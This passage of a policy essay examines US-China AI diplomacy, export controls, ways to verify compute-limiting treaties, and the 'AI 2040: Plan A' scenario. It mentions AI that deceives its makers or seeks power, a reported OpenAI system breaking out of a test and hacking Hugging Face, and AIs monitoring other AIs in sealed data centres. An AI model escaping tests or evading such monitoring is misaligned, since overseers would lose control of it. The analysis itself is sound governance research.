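If Bessent's broadest description is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. But the evidence for it is weaker, because both governments published the 2024 statement, while the evidence for this understanding comes from an interview with an American official. China has neither confirmed nor denied it, and Xi's general remark about human control could include weapons. Still, given the conflicting accounts of the Beijing meeting, treating the understanding as a commitment would be unwise until China confirms it.

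"Human control" may also mean different things to the two governments. Chinese rules already require AI to respect the state's political values, so Chinese officials may take the phrase to mean control by the state. American officials are more likely to mean control by a commander or a company. The two governments could agree that a machine must not start a war and still disagree about who should be able to overrule it.

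Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the summit, saying they could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That same week in Geneva, the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. An informal understanding with China fits that position because it gives no court, inspector or third country a say in American military decisions.

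### Chips, models and export controls

While the presidents talked about shared risks, their governments were tightening controls on each other. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions on 16 November, and they took effect three days later, the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. The restrictions address a gap in earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but not from renting them in another country's data centre. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

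Chinese companies can still buy some American chips under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the most advanced of these was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, but that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own. If China is determined to stop depending on American suppliers, permission to buy more H200s may not be much of an incentive for restraint. Access to rented computing power might be a better offer, at least until Chinese factories catch up.

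On 16 October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft does not restrict foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. That could be sincere, but the controls would also give China something to trade for relief from American ones.

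The dispute over distillation is harder to settle. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products.

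Part of this dispute is factual. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official describes distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Better evidence could help resolve that disagreement, but it would not settle whether learning from a competitor's product is theft, or who should profit from it.

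Distillation could also get in the way of safety testing. To test a model thoroughly, an evaluator may send it many thousands of questions and record the answers, and a competitor would do the same to collect material for copying it. An American company trying to prevent Chinese distillation will therefore be reluctant to give Chinese evaluators access to its models. The governments could exchange testing methods instead of access to models, but then each would have to trust the other's results.

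The contest has not stopped the talks. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety three days after the Commerce Department acted, which suggests that China sees the talks as more than a way to get chips. But China also had other reasons to stay polite, because the two governments had still not decided what to do about a tariff truce or tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction.

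### How far fears of catastrophe overlap

Official Chinese documents openly discuss the loss of human control over AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, does not rule out AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. A revised version in 2025 made preventing a loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it also covers many ordinary dangers, so readers can't tell from the text how seriously Chinese leaders take the extreme ones.

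American policy under Trump puts more emphasis on misuse by enemies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) tells officials to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also supports research on making AI easier to understand and control, partly because the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems. But its full title begins with "Winning the Race", and it treats falling behind China as a danger in its own right.

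Both governments worry about terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and both say that humans should stay in charge. They differ more over whether AI itself could become a threat, and over what to do about it. This disagreement is mainly about facts, but it might also reflect their positions in the AI race, since a country that is behind gives up less by accepting a joint limit.

Scientists from the two countries have gone much further. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At a meeting in Beijing in 2024, they proposed red lines against AI that can copy or improve itself without permission, seek power, deceive its makers, or help build weapons of mass destruction. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, gives the full recommendations from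 their next meeting, held in Venice later that year:

- States should create an international body to coordinate their safety authorities. Governments would register advanced models and agree on "tripwires", or warning signs that call for a response.
- Developers should have to show their own governments that a model will not cross the red lines. A model that reached an early-warning threshold would need a safety case, a detailed argument that its design makes serious harm unlikely.
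- Independent funds should support research on safety and verification. They would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development.

The Venice plan leaves each country to regulate its own companies at first, which might make it easier for China and the United States to accept. It also suggests closing markets to products that fail to meet global standards, the kind of penalty that Poirier and Hoffman linked to more successful treaties. The two governments have taken up only the easiest part, reporting incidents. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a second step. The governments have not announced any red lines or thresholds.

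These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on detailed rules despite living under very different political systems. The statements are weaker evidence of what other experts think, because scientists who worry about catastrophe are the most likely to attend these dialogues. The scientists also don't have to give up a lead or explain a concession to voters. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which he credits with helping to achieve several arms-control treaties. Pugwash first met in 1957, six years before the first of these treaties, and AI developers may not give governments that long.

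### Two readings of the record

A hopeful observer would see a narrow shared interest that is slowly growing. Neither country wants an AI accident to start a war, and a channel for warnings serves that interest without requiring much trust. The subject has also widened since 2024, from nuclear weapons to AI incidents and perhaps to other military decisions. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability outlast the leaders' personal relationship.

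A sceptic would reply that the agreements have required no sacrifice from either side, since neither has given up a weapon, a chip or a training run. Trump said in September that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the importance they place on competing makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who announced a precautionary slowdown in September, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

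The sceptic has the better case on the military understanding, which has no agreed public wording. The incident channel is more promising, because both countries would gain from using it even if they kept competing on AI. It would become a real commitment once they defined what counts as an incident, named the people who would respond to reports, and reported an incident that embarrassed them. If the United States warned China about an accident at an American company, that would be much stronger evidence of cooperation than another statement about human control.

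The presidents are due to meet for the fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. Tariffs will probably take up most of their attention, and the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The two governments could still publish a definition of an incident or a common text on military AI, since either document would need only their own agreement.

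## Whether inspection can replace trust

The new incident channel between the United States and China depends on each government reporting its own accidents. A limit on AI development would require more than self-reporting, because each government would want to verify for itself that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with the atomic bomb in 1946 and failed to solve it.

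On 14 June that year, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry, from the uranium mines onwards, and its inspectors would search every country for secret work. Once this system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the few it had. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

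The order of steps in each plan favoured the country that proposed it. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs while foreigners mapped Soviet mines and factories. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check for the bomb programme that the Soviet Union was secretly running.

The two sides also quarrelled over punishment. Baruch wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing penalties for violations. The Soviet Union expected to lose most votes at the UN, so it insisted on keeping its veto. In December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

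The governments negotiating the Baruch Plan disagreed about who should take the first risk and who should judge a violation, so better inspectors would not have saved it. An AI agreement would raise both questions again, along with the technical question of what inspectors could find out.

### A draft limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably wipe out humanity. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a treaty to postpone it, possibly for decades. The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

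- Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations, or a trillion trillion.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone may train a smaller model without permission.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its rated maximum, 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in 18 days and reach 10²⁴ operations in almost five years.

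The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge. Neither could outvote the other, so each would in effect have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. Scher and colleagues see no political will for the full treaty yet, so they suggest starting with openness and confidence-building and adding the restrictions in stages. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly recommends that Washington use its new AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

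### Declaring data centres and tracking chips

Each government would begin by declaring its large data centres. Most would be hard to hide, because their buildings and power supply are visible from satellites. In a podcast interview about another proposal, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give an estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large sites that governments could declare.

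Outsiders can already check some of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite pictures of data centres in Ajman and Memphis with company announcements and found that they did not always match. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Satellite pictures cost little compared with a data centre, but governments would still need to agree on which sites they must declare and accept a duty to answer questions about suspicious ones. A cheat could spread chips among ordinary-looking buildings, since a picture of a roof doesn't show how many chips are under it.

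Tracking the chips would close part of this gap. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN brief, so auditors in a few factories could record most new chips and follow them to their buyers. China's own factories would need auditors too. Governments already use sales records to enforce export controls, but the scale of smuggling into China shows that those records miss many chips.

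Engineers could also make chips that help prove their location. A chip would answer a signal from a nearby server, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key, so a thief who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Finding the chips that companies have already sold would probably take the most work. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The easiest way to cheat is to hide chips before the count begins, so the number that could be hidden grows with each year of delay.

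### Inspecting sites

Remote checks would not be enough at first, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices. The United States and Russia accepted similar but less intrusive inspections under New START, a nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011 and let each country inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspection can replace some trust between rivals, but only while the host country keeps letting inspectors in.

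An AI inspector would have more to watch than a missile inspector. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a technical design, calls for constant monitoring of who enters a data centre, which machines they touch, how the monitoring cables run and whether the servers give off suspicious radio signals. The main way to cheat would be to replace or alter the monitoring equipment. A government could secretly practise this on a copy of the equipment, so the draft relies on random inspections and several layers of defence.

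Guards and inspectors would add to the cost, but a government may worry more about letting a rival into sensitive buildings. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman asks who would inspect computing sites with links to the military. Exempting those sites would give governments an obvious place to cheat.

### Confirming what a computation is for

The American Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which formed the basis of the Baruch Plan, argued that inspecting nationally owned nuclear plants would not be enough, because the same plants could make material for power stations or bombs. AI chips pose a similar problem, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers.

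MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify an agreement lists three approaches. Data centres could log what their chips do. Inspectors could repeat some of the work on hardware that both sides trust, or infer the type of work from outside signs such as power use and network traffic. Power use is probably the weakest evidence, since an operator can schedule calculations to imitate a different pattern of use.

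Network traffic is harder to disguise, because the machines in a large training run have to keep exchanging corrections to the model. One full set of corrections to a model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes up about a terabyte, at one byte per number. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send that set, but it could still send ordinary text answers. Developers can compress the corrections and send them less often, however, so the limit would slow forbidden training without ruling it out.

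Repeating the work gives stronger evidence, and inspectors need to repeat only a little of it, because catching one forbidden task is enough to expose the cheating. If they check one task in a thousand at random, the chance of missing all of n forbidden tasks is 0.999ⁿ. A government that slipped in 1,000 forbidden tasks would escape detection 37% of the time, but one that slipped in 5,000 would escape less than 1% of the time.

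### Protecting secrets

The records that would prove what the chips did also contain companies' trade secrets and customers' private conversations. MIRI's second approach needs hardware that both sides trust, but neither the United States nor China is likely to trust a chip that the other has made. The working draft tries to do without such hardware:

1. Simple devices on the network cables turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal what the data says. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the readable records.
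2. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching records, and cannot substitute false ones because their hashes would differ.
3. Computers in a sealed room with no outside connection examine the records and release only an answer agreed in advance, such as whether the model was on a permitted list.

Each side would check the important results on its own equipment, so a secret flaw in the other side's chips would not be enough to fool it. The draft also discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. Producing one can currently take a million times as much computing as the original task, so the proofs would suit only very small samples.

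The parts of an inspection system mostly exist, but the complete system does not. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) expects comparable technology to take one or two years to prepare. The working draft aims for monitoring that adds less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimated initial cost of several billion dollars, followed by 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. These are targets and forecasts for equipment that nobody has used at full scale. *If you can't trust then verify*, a sympathetic account of one such proposal, warns that many pieces still need extensive work.

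Part of the delay is political. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* explains that some tools can check only one kind of claim, so the company needs governments to say which claims matter most. According to the working draft, the hardest violation to catch would be using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. Detecting that requires a person or a program to read what the model was asked to do.

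Inspection also worries people who have no AI secrets to protect. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, replied to critics who saw chip tracking as the start of an "Orwellian dystopia". Sealed rooms would protect users from a foreign government better than from their own, which could still demand the readable records from the operator. How much that matters depends on what people think the state should be allowed to know about them, so a measure that makes up for missing trust can start a new disagreement over values.

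### What 1.5% could do

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has proposed a deal under which the United States and China would slow AI development until about 2040. Under *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments would jointly control new chips, find existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each could send auditors. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote small parts of the plan, reports that the group expects to account for at least 98.5% of a rival's chips.

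Whether that is enough depends on what the other 1.5% could do. The table applies this figure to two national stocks of chips, the smaller roughly what Chinese companies own and the larger close to the American total. It uses the same chip speed as before.

| | Stock of 1 million H100-equivalents | Stock of 14 million |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | 15,000 | 210,000 |
| Time to reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit | About 2 days | About 3 hours |
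| Operations possible in a year, as a multiple of the limit | About 190 | About 2,650 |
| Power needed, with cooling | About 21 megawatts | About 290 megawatts |

A large factory can use 21 megawatts, so the smaller hidden stock might escape notice. It would be much harder to hide 290 megawatts.

Under the MIRI treaty, even 15,000 missing chips would be a serious failure, because their owner could break the treaty's main limit every two days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Plan A can tolerate a small hidden stock more easily because it lets the monitored projects keep advancing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

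That estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. With 1.5% hidden, the declared chips outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued, after about 3.8 years (log 66 / log 3) the hidden chips could train whatever the entire declared stock can train today. This calculation ignores the staff and experiments that a secret project would also need, so it is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

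The 98.5% figure also looks ambitious. The low and high estimates of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 80 times the 15,000 in the example. Plan A would use customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace missing chips, but smugglers presumably avoid leaving accurate records.

If inspectors found a violation, Plan A would let the injured side respond without anyone's permission. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. Each country could therefore disable the other's AI on its own, which would avoid a quarrel over vetoes like the one in 1946. But each could also damage the other's economy this way during a dispute about something else.

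### What inspection cannot settle

People have to decide what inspection results mean, however good the equipment is. A mismatched hash could result from cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. Under the working draft, the system is expected to screen millions of tasks a day. Even if only one check in a million failed by accident, inspectors would get several false alarms every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon end the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off violations as errors. The draft calls for a step-by-step procedure to determine whether a failure was due to error or malice, but does not specify its design.

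Evidence of danger can be even more ambiguous than evidence of cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the problem with nuclear deterrence. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a warning about AI might consist of experts disagreeing about a new training method. In one episode of the Plan A scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's discovery that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents settle the matter by bargaining and threats. The essay objects that governments won't expose their economies to a rival without knowing how they would resolve such disputes. One of the plan's writers replied that openness would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to improvise a settlement. That may be true, but the 1946 fight over the veto suggests that governments will want to know how disputes will be settled before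 they admit inspectors.

More efficient algorithms would weaken any limit based on counting chips. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach the MIRI limit today. After two more years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in under seven months. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing by a factor of about seven on its own.

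They would therefore restrict research as well as training, and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But inspectors can't count ideas, and a ban on publishing some of them would be much harder to reconcile with American free speech law than with Chinese practice.

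Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and would make AI companies publish their research so that outsiders could spot dangerous work. In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic argued that this could help someone find an algorithm that needs only modest hardware, and wanted tight restrictions on sharing that knowledge. Another participant replied that if American and Chinese officials shared the secret, each government could run the algorithm without the other knowing. Both objections are strong, though Plan A also includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms. If one that ran on a few ordinary computers did appear, the old inspections would fail whether research was secret or public.

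Some rules are hard to inspect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that detailed regulation of mobile devices, such as weapons that use AI, faces severe political obstacles. The understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen would also be hard to inspect. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether a human will approve its next target, and a software update could change this after they leave.

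Governments may also disagree about what a limit is for, which matters as soon as someone proposes to raise it. Finke points out that different parties might fear AI that escapes control, military instability, engineered pandemics or unemployment. A government worried mainly about pandemics might want to raise the limit once models reliably refused to help make viruses, while one worried about losing control of AI would see little reason to.

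The new organisation in Finke's plan would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Finke finds that the conditions most closely tied to the danger, such as progress in safety research, are harder to verify than whether a set date has passed. Interested parties could also manipulate the results. AI companies might meet the wording of a condition without making their systems safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents on purpose.

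The member states would have to approve the conditions, because Finke expects some to be more worried about AI than others and doesn't want the organisation to impose standards that are too lax or too strict. If they could not agree within five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end. A government that wanted to start racing again could comply with every inspection, reject each proposed condition and wait for the treaty to expire.

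## If shared control works

A treaty that only postponed superintelligence would leave governments to decide what to do with the extra time. The most detailed answer so far is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Six people wrote it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Both also worked on *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Vice President Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

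Plan A is a year-by-year story that runs to 2040, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The American government makes good choices in the story because the project wrote it that way. Other governments follow their own interests and may try to thwart the United States, according to Astral Codex Ten. Lawfare reported that by August, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance that governments would choose Plan A to 18%, from 15%. The change followed an incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face.

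Kokotajlo compares such scenarios to military war games. He told Lawfare that in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, the player acting as the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north. The planners dismissed the result, and the Americans later carried out a similar ambush. But a war game includes someone who tries to defeat the plan, whereas the American side in Plan A always cooperates with it. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

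### From an election to a deal

In the story, AI would reach superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, which changes little. By 2028 AI dominates the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five options:

- Plan D is to race at full speed.
- Plan C is to give up a few months of the American lead for the sake of safety.
- Plan B is to slow down and also hold China back, through export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.
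- Plan A is to agree with China on slower, open development.
- Plan S is to shut development down.

The winner chooses Plan A in 2029. By then a series of alarming new models has convinced the government that it cannot control events while racing. China accepts because it shares some of these fears, and because an enforced tie is better for it than losing.

Almost nothing important happens in the story until the two countries make their deal. Kokotajlo now has doubts about that order, and he told Lawfare that serious American regulation should probably come first. It might be easier to pass, and China might be more willing to join a system that the United States already had.

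### The terms and the timetable

Under the deal, companies train new models only in data centres that both governments can inspect. They publish how they train their models but keep the weights private. Customers use the finished models in separate data centres, and their conversations are not published. The two governments set a common ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it for everyone at the same time. Because companies can read one another's methods, firms in several countries catch up with the leaders.

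Other governments join as observers with little real voting power. In return for following the rules, they get access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

The ceiling on AI capability rises quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, the governments pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They use millions or billions of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. The systems work inside sealed data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Around 2040, once everyone is confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though Astral Codex Ten supports delaying it until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise a delay.

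The plan keeps moving because it assumes that no treaty will last. The nuclear treaties START and New START together lasted a few decades. Hidden chips would also become more dangerous over time as algorithms improved.

### What would change if it worked

People would hardly notice the slowdown in AI development. Kokotajlo expects countries to limit economic growth to about one doubling a year, compared with 3% or 4% now. AI would take over most office jobs, and the United States would pay each citizen a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033. By 2035 the dividend would be $1.6 million, adjusted for steeply falling prices, which would require it to grow eightfold in each of those two years. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan could survive much slower growth.

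Security would improve mainly because each government could see what the other was building. But rapid growth would create a new rivalry. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a quarter every year (2.5 / 2 = 1.25) and be about nine times as large after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-run industry to special zones that all sides monitor.

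The risk of catastrophe would fall because researchers would have years to find and correct mistakes, and because a company would gain little from recklessly pursuing a discovery it had to publish. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%.

Nate Soares of MIRI, whose reaction Zvi quotes, doubts the plan would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. But he thinks trying the plan might produce evidence frightening enough to persuade leaders to stop altogether.

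### A UN-centred model

Plan A is mostly a bargain between two governments. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, has studied arrangements that would include many more. It asked 229 respondents from 65 countries to rate rules and governance models for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do a very wide range of tasks. One model would put a new UN agency in charge and leave some work to existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Another would gather the most powerful chips into a few internationally supervised centres and give every member of the treaty equal access. The respondents were people interested enough in the subject to take part, so their ratings are weak evidence of what governments would accept.

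In 2025 an expert panel took similar ideas to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents. Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, chaired the panel, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were members. Its report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, called for a special session of the Assembly, an observatory to give early warnings, and a system for certifying AI as safe. It also proposed a UN framework convention and a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. A framework convention usually sets general aims and leaves detailed limits for later, as the UN climate convention did in 1992.

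| | Plan A | UN-centred model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, with other states as observers | Potentially all UN members |
| First step | A deal between two presidents | A special session of the General Assembly |
| Welfare | Rapid growth, with benefits shared on terms the two powers accept | Poorer countries have more say over the benefits |
| Security | Each power can inspect the other and shut down its new data centres | Depends on whether both powers join and accept inspection |
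| Catastrophe | A common ceiling on capability slows development | Certification could slow development, if the leading countries obey it |
| Main political weakness | Two governments may serve themselves | The leading powers may stay out |

The UN model has a better claim to represent the people who would live with the results. But the United States rejects global governance of AI and objected even to a UN panel that only writes reports. A convention without the United States would leave most of the world's AI chips outside the rules.

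Governments could combine the two models. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries then secured changes, including the promise to negotiate disarmament. An AI treaty could begin the same way. Smaller countries would have the most influence before the two powers settled the terms and while they still wanted everyone else to join.

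### Who settles disputes

Plan A has no agreed way for the United States and China to decide which research to ban. In the story, governments forbid a practice when most of them think it unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that states usually sign agreements to rely less on bargaining power. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, exists so that a small country can win a case against a large one.

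The gap matters more because either side could shut down the other's new data centres. The essay warns that a country whose economy depended less on AI could threaten to shut down everyone's data centres, knowing that its rival would lose more.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. According to the essay, a better one probably doesn't exist, because each country would reject a procedure that favoured the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

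A default rule might partly solve this problem. If the two governments disagreed about a technique, the stricter view could apply for six months while independent scientists tested the technique. This would give each side a temporary veto, which it could abuse to delay a rival's discovery. But a dispute over a six-month delay would be better than one in which the only sanction was destroying part of the world economy.

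### What Washington would give up

Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman argues that these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make, and that a deal preserving a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In the plan's projections, which Forethought cites, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

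Anthropic, a leading American company, has argued for nearly the opposite policy. It wants tighter export controls and action against distillation, and thinks these measures could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It also supports talking to Chinese experts about safety, and says a larger lead would help. But after Plan A appeared, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow development and coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

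Zvi agrees that it would be hard to find terms both countries would accept, but replies that deals often look impossible until the gains become large enough. That is true of some peace treaties, but it doesn't show that the gains from this deal would be large enough, or that both governments would notice them in time. The United States would probably be more willing to accept a version that left it with more computing power, and China might still agree if the alternative was to fall further behind. Kokotajlo concedes that if China caught up by itself, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

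Chinese leaders might also understand the danger and still refuse. Friedman suggests that they could prefer weaker AI under the Communist Party's control to stronger AI in an international system that exposed sensitive research. More evidence of risk might not change their minds, because the disagreement is partly about what is worth protecting. An American president would need help from Congress, the courts and the private owners of the data centres, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent.

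Friedman would start smaller, with limited inspections, reversible concessions, outside arbitration and withdrawal periods. Such a deal would be easier to sign, but on its own it would probably not delay superintelligence by ten years.

### If the deal collapses

According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If it did, the world would have far more chips than when the agreement began, and companies that used AI to automate AI research could race to superintelligence much faster than they could have without the deal. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder".

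The danger depends on how much faster research goes with more computing power. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. Forethought cites a figure from his group of five times as fast. The table shows what each figure implies for a final sprint to superintelligence that would have taken a year at the start of the deal.

| Year of collapse | Compute, compared with the start | If tenfold compute triples speed | If tenfold compute makes it five times as fast |
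|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 6 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 4.5 days | About 14 hours |

Plan A's response to cheating is the power to destroy the new data centres. Using it would return both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, because it would lose its own data centres too. Fear of suffering in return discourages a country from launching a nuclear attack, but here a similar fear would discourage it from punishing a cheat. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy.

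Forethought therefore leans towards freezing chip production at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to dismantle factories that had already made people rich. However, the resulting systems might be harder to understand, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

The years of safety research could also make a later race less dangerous, even if it was faster. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends largely on how dangerous the present race is. As an illustration, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds, and treat the 48% as the chance of a complete collapse. Plan A is then safer than racing now if

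0.52 × 5% + 0.48 × (risk after a collapse) < risk of racing now

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe from racing now at 10% should accept the plan only if the risk after a collapse would be below about 15%. Someone who puts it at 50% should accept the plan even if catastrophe would be almost certain after a collapse. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about the plan because they estimate the risk of racing differently.

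### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence could cure deadly diseases, people it could have saved would die during a ten-year delay. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could have prevented half of these deaths, a delay from 2030 to 2040 would result in 300 million more deaths, or about 3.6% of the world's present population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 3.6 percentage points.

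Plan A's defenders think less would be lost, because the world would have AI at the level of top human experts by about 2035. If those systems delivered most of the medical benefits, the delay would be closer to five years, and the threshold would fall to about 1.8 points. Astral Codex Ten expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan. According to Semafor, today's AI could support years of innovation and growth even if its development stopped, provided companies kept building data centres.

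These totals leave out a disagreement about values. A person with terminal cancer is harmed most by waiting, while a child gains most from a lower risk of extinction. A government might also reasonably give more weight to identifiable patients than to uncertain future disasters.

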